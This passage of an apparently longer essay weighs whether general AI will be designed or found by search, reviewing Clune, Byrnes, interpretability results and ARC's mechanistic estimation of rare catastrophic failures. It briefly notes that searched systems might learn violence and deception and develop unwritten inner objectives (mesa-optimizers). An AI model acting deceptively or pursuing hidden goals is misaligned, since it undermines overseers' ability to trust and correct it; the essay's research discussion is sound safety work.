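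Christiano's main hope for design is that AI systems will do it, which would let it use as much computing as search. He was still unsure whether design would win, and preferred to prepare for a future that relies on dangerous kinds of search. The AI systems would also have to explain their designs in a way people can follow. Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but a specialist could hardly read it.

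### Clune's case for searching

The same disagreement applies to learning algorithms. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls the usual approach the manual path, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and someone must eventually combine them. Clune lists more than 50 possible blocks, calls the list very partial, and says that notable attempts to combine them had used about six to thirteen.

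Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a search that would produce general AI by itself. It would search for network structures, learning algorithms, and environments in which to train them. Clune thinks this path will probably succeed first, but is highly uncertain. In computer vision, people spent decades designing detectors for features such as edges and textures, and from about 2012 learned detectors overtook them. Clune expects learned learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. Evolution also shows that a search without understanding can produce general intelligence, although it needed an enormous amount of computation.

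Clune doubts that anyone could reach general AI by selecting directly for intelligence, even with a good test. An experimenter who started with bacteria and gave them IQ tests couldn't tell which ones to breed, because they would all score zero. An exhaustive search doesn't have this problem, because it tests every candidate and doesn't rely on the scores of poor ones to find better ones.

Generating suitable environments is a problem even with unlimited compute. Clune points out that no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that writes poetry. AIXI could replace the searches for network structures and learning algorithms, but it would still need suitable environments.

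Clune concedes that using an AI-generating algorithm is more dangerous than having people build a system piece by piece. It would probably produce a very large black box whose values would be less likely to match human ones. If the algorithm's environments rewarded survival in fierce competition, the resulting system might learn violence and deception. But Clune adds that ordinary networks may become so hard to understand that the extra opacity makes no difference.

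### Byrnes's case for designing

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) predicts that people will write the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves and use search only to find its settings and what it learns. Byrnes compares engineers to evolution, the code they write to the human genome, training to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model to an adult.

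Byrnes argues that search suits programs that are very complicated but quick to run. An image classifier has to store what trucks look like, which is too complicated to write by hand, and it can run thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm rests on fairly simple principles, but one run can take weeks on a supercomputer. If each trial takes months, the search gets too little feedback to do more than adjust settings such as the learning rate.

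Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* supports this argument. The best way known to use a fixed amount of compute is to train one large model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different training methods.

Byrnes also expects a learner found by search to run slowly. For example, if the search can use only networks that multiply matrices, a learner that has to sort a list must do so with matrix multiplications, which could take many times longer than using the chip's ordinary instructions. Byrnes notes that searching over low-level machine instructions would solve this problem, but doesn't think such a search is feasible.

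Unlimited compute would make the search feasible, even if each trial were slow. But Byrnes also points out that a candidate can pass a test of learning by already knowing the answers. This problem didn't arise in human evolution because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the outer layer of an adult's brain has over 100 trillion connections. Nearly all of a person's knowledge therefore has to come from experience.

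A tight length limit on candidates would have the same effect, but 100 megabytes can hold the text of about a hundred long books.

### Replies to Byrnes

One reader objected that researchers had already searched for learning algorithms, and cited AutoML-Zero and an evolutionary search from 2021. The 2021 search had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. Byrnes answered that this search had only filled in one formula within what were probably thousands of lines of human-written code. By Byrnes's estimate, the formula contained at most 104 bits, and the researchers had made sure that existing methods were among the options.

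AutoML-Zero is a better counterexample because people wrote none of the lines in its programs, and choosing a program's operations alone can take about 387 bits. But its best program only slightly outperformed a two-layer neural network.

Byrnes also wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no search for a fundamentally new learning algorithm had produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since beaten the best published rules on Atari with a rule that nobody can write down in readable form. People still designed the agent that uses the rule, so DiscoRL supports part of each prediction.

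Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and others argued that ordinary training had already produced something that learns by a method nobody designed. GPT-3 could read a few examples in its input and apply what they had in common to a new one. Byrnes replied that a model with fixed weights can't keep building new ideas on top of one another, as a student of linear algebra has to. Shah suggested giving the model an external memory.

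Results on ARC-AGI-3 favour Shah's side, because models with fixed weights worked out unfamiliar games using their notes and retained reasoning. But those games involve much less to learn than linear algebra, so the results don't settle how far this kind of learning can go.

Another reader thought that weak progress in this field should raise estimates of the compute needed but not rule out success. In that reader's example, finding a general learner might take about $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$. That factor of 100,000 would matter a great deal to a company, but not to someone using Yitz's laptop, which has unlimited compute.

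### Do products of search have to be opaque?

According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of the company's research on language models, "nobody really knows" how these models work internally. But research published in 2026 suggests that many of their parts are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

A neuron in a neural network combines its inputs into a single number and passes it on. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues against the standard view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts and so reveal little when studied one at a time. When positive and negative activations are counted separately, Cammarata estimates, about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*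 (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Small groups of neurons can also control particular behaviours. About 100 are enough to control what a language model does on a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers the layers that contain such neurons fairly tractable already but expects other parts of the network to need different tools.

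These findings count against Flint's expectation that search produces unreadable parts, because these models weren't trained to be readable. But the findings are far from explaining the whole model. If Cammarata's estimate also held for a model with a million neurons, about 100,000 of them would still have no single main job. Even a complete list of the neurons' jobs might not reveal what they do together, just as a list of employees' job titles wouldn't reveal that several of them were planning a fraud.

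The findings also apply to networks trained by gradient descent, but may not carry over to the shortest program in an enumeration. Readable code repeats itself and keeps separate tasks apart even when combining them would save space. Selecting for the shortest program removes any repetition or separation that adds unnecessary length.

Flint reviews work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that suggests a remedy. When data is limited, many models usually perform about equally well, and Rudin argues that some of them are likely to be readable. Her group looks for the best model of a very simple type, such as a short list of if-then rules. An unlimited search could similarly pick the most readable of the candidates that pass. But someone would first have to write a readability test that a computer could apply, and there might be no readable general learner that also runs fast enough.

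### A readable learner can learn something unreadable

Understanding the learning algorithm might not be enough. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Wyeth suggests that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Language models already show a milder version of this. Their training procedure is fairly simple, but the trained models are extremely complicated, partly because the world is complicated. Programmers don't code in the fact that tyres are usually black, so the model has to learn it, along with a vast number of other facts.

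Wyeth also cites Shane Legg's theorem that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. A search with a length limit can therefore find only learners that fail on some sufficiently complex sequences.

One reader replied that an elegant, well-understood design can still block particular failures, although a safe system would have to block all of them. Others would accept an unreadable model of the world if people could read the part that determines the system's goals. Wyeth doubts that a short algorithm makes this easier, because such an algorithm might also develop inner objectives that its authors didn't write, as in Hubinger and colleagues' account of mesa-optimizers.

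Even if a program search found a learning algorithm only ten readable lines long, the algorithm's actions after a year of experience would depend on the model it had built from that experience.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

ARC wants to use a model's structure without requiring a person to understand all of it. It aims to estimate from the weights how often a model would do something catastrophic, and then to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

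Suppose a model fails only when 40 independent conditions hold at once, and each holds half the time. It fails on about one input in a trillion. A tester who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see no failures, so they can't distinguish this model from one that never fails. Someone who finds the 40 conditions in the weights can multiply their probabilities to get the failure rate without seeing a failure.

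ARC has no precise definition of a *mechanistic* estimate yet, but it uses the term for one that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its example is estimating the share of numbers up to $2^{30}$ that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 checked numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60 per cent for all the numbers. The mechanistic method starts from 50 per cent and uses the 100 results only for the numbers that were checked, not as evidence about the rest. This raises the estimate to about 50.000001 per cent, which is much closer to the truth.

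The method's estimates can be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. ARC hopes that whenever an estimate fails, there is a structural reason that someone can find and add to the calculation.

ARC also conjectures that mechanistic estimates can at least match random sampling for every type of network, averaged over random examples of that type. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*. One of its best results so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The algorithm estimates a network's average output over random inputs by calculating the mean, spread and finer statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. On networks with random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less compute than sampling needs.

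A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so this result is still far from ARC's aim. Training adds structure that can make the usual assumptions fail. ARC would need to detect that structure and correct for it, but it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. It has also done little concrete work on realistic inputs, and it has no mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants to reward.

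Detecting the structure in a finished program may not be practical. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. ARC therefore plans to watch a network's training and record new structure as it forms, but this wouldn't work for a program found by enumeration, because it was never trained.

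Scrambling offers no such protection against unlimited compute, because the owner of Yitz's laptop could run the program on every input up to some length.
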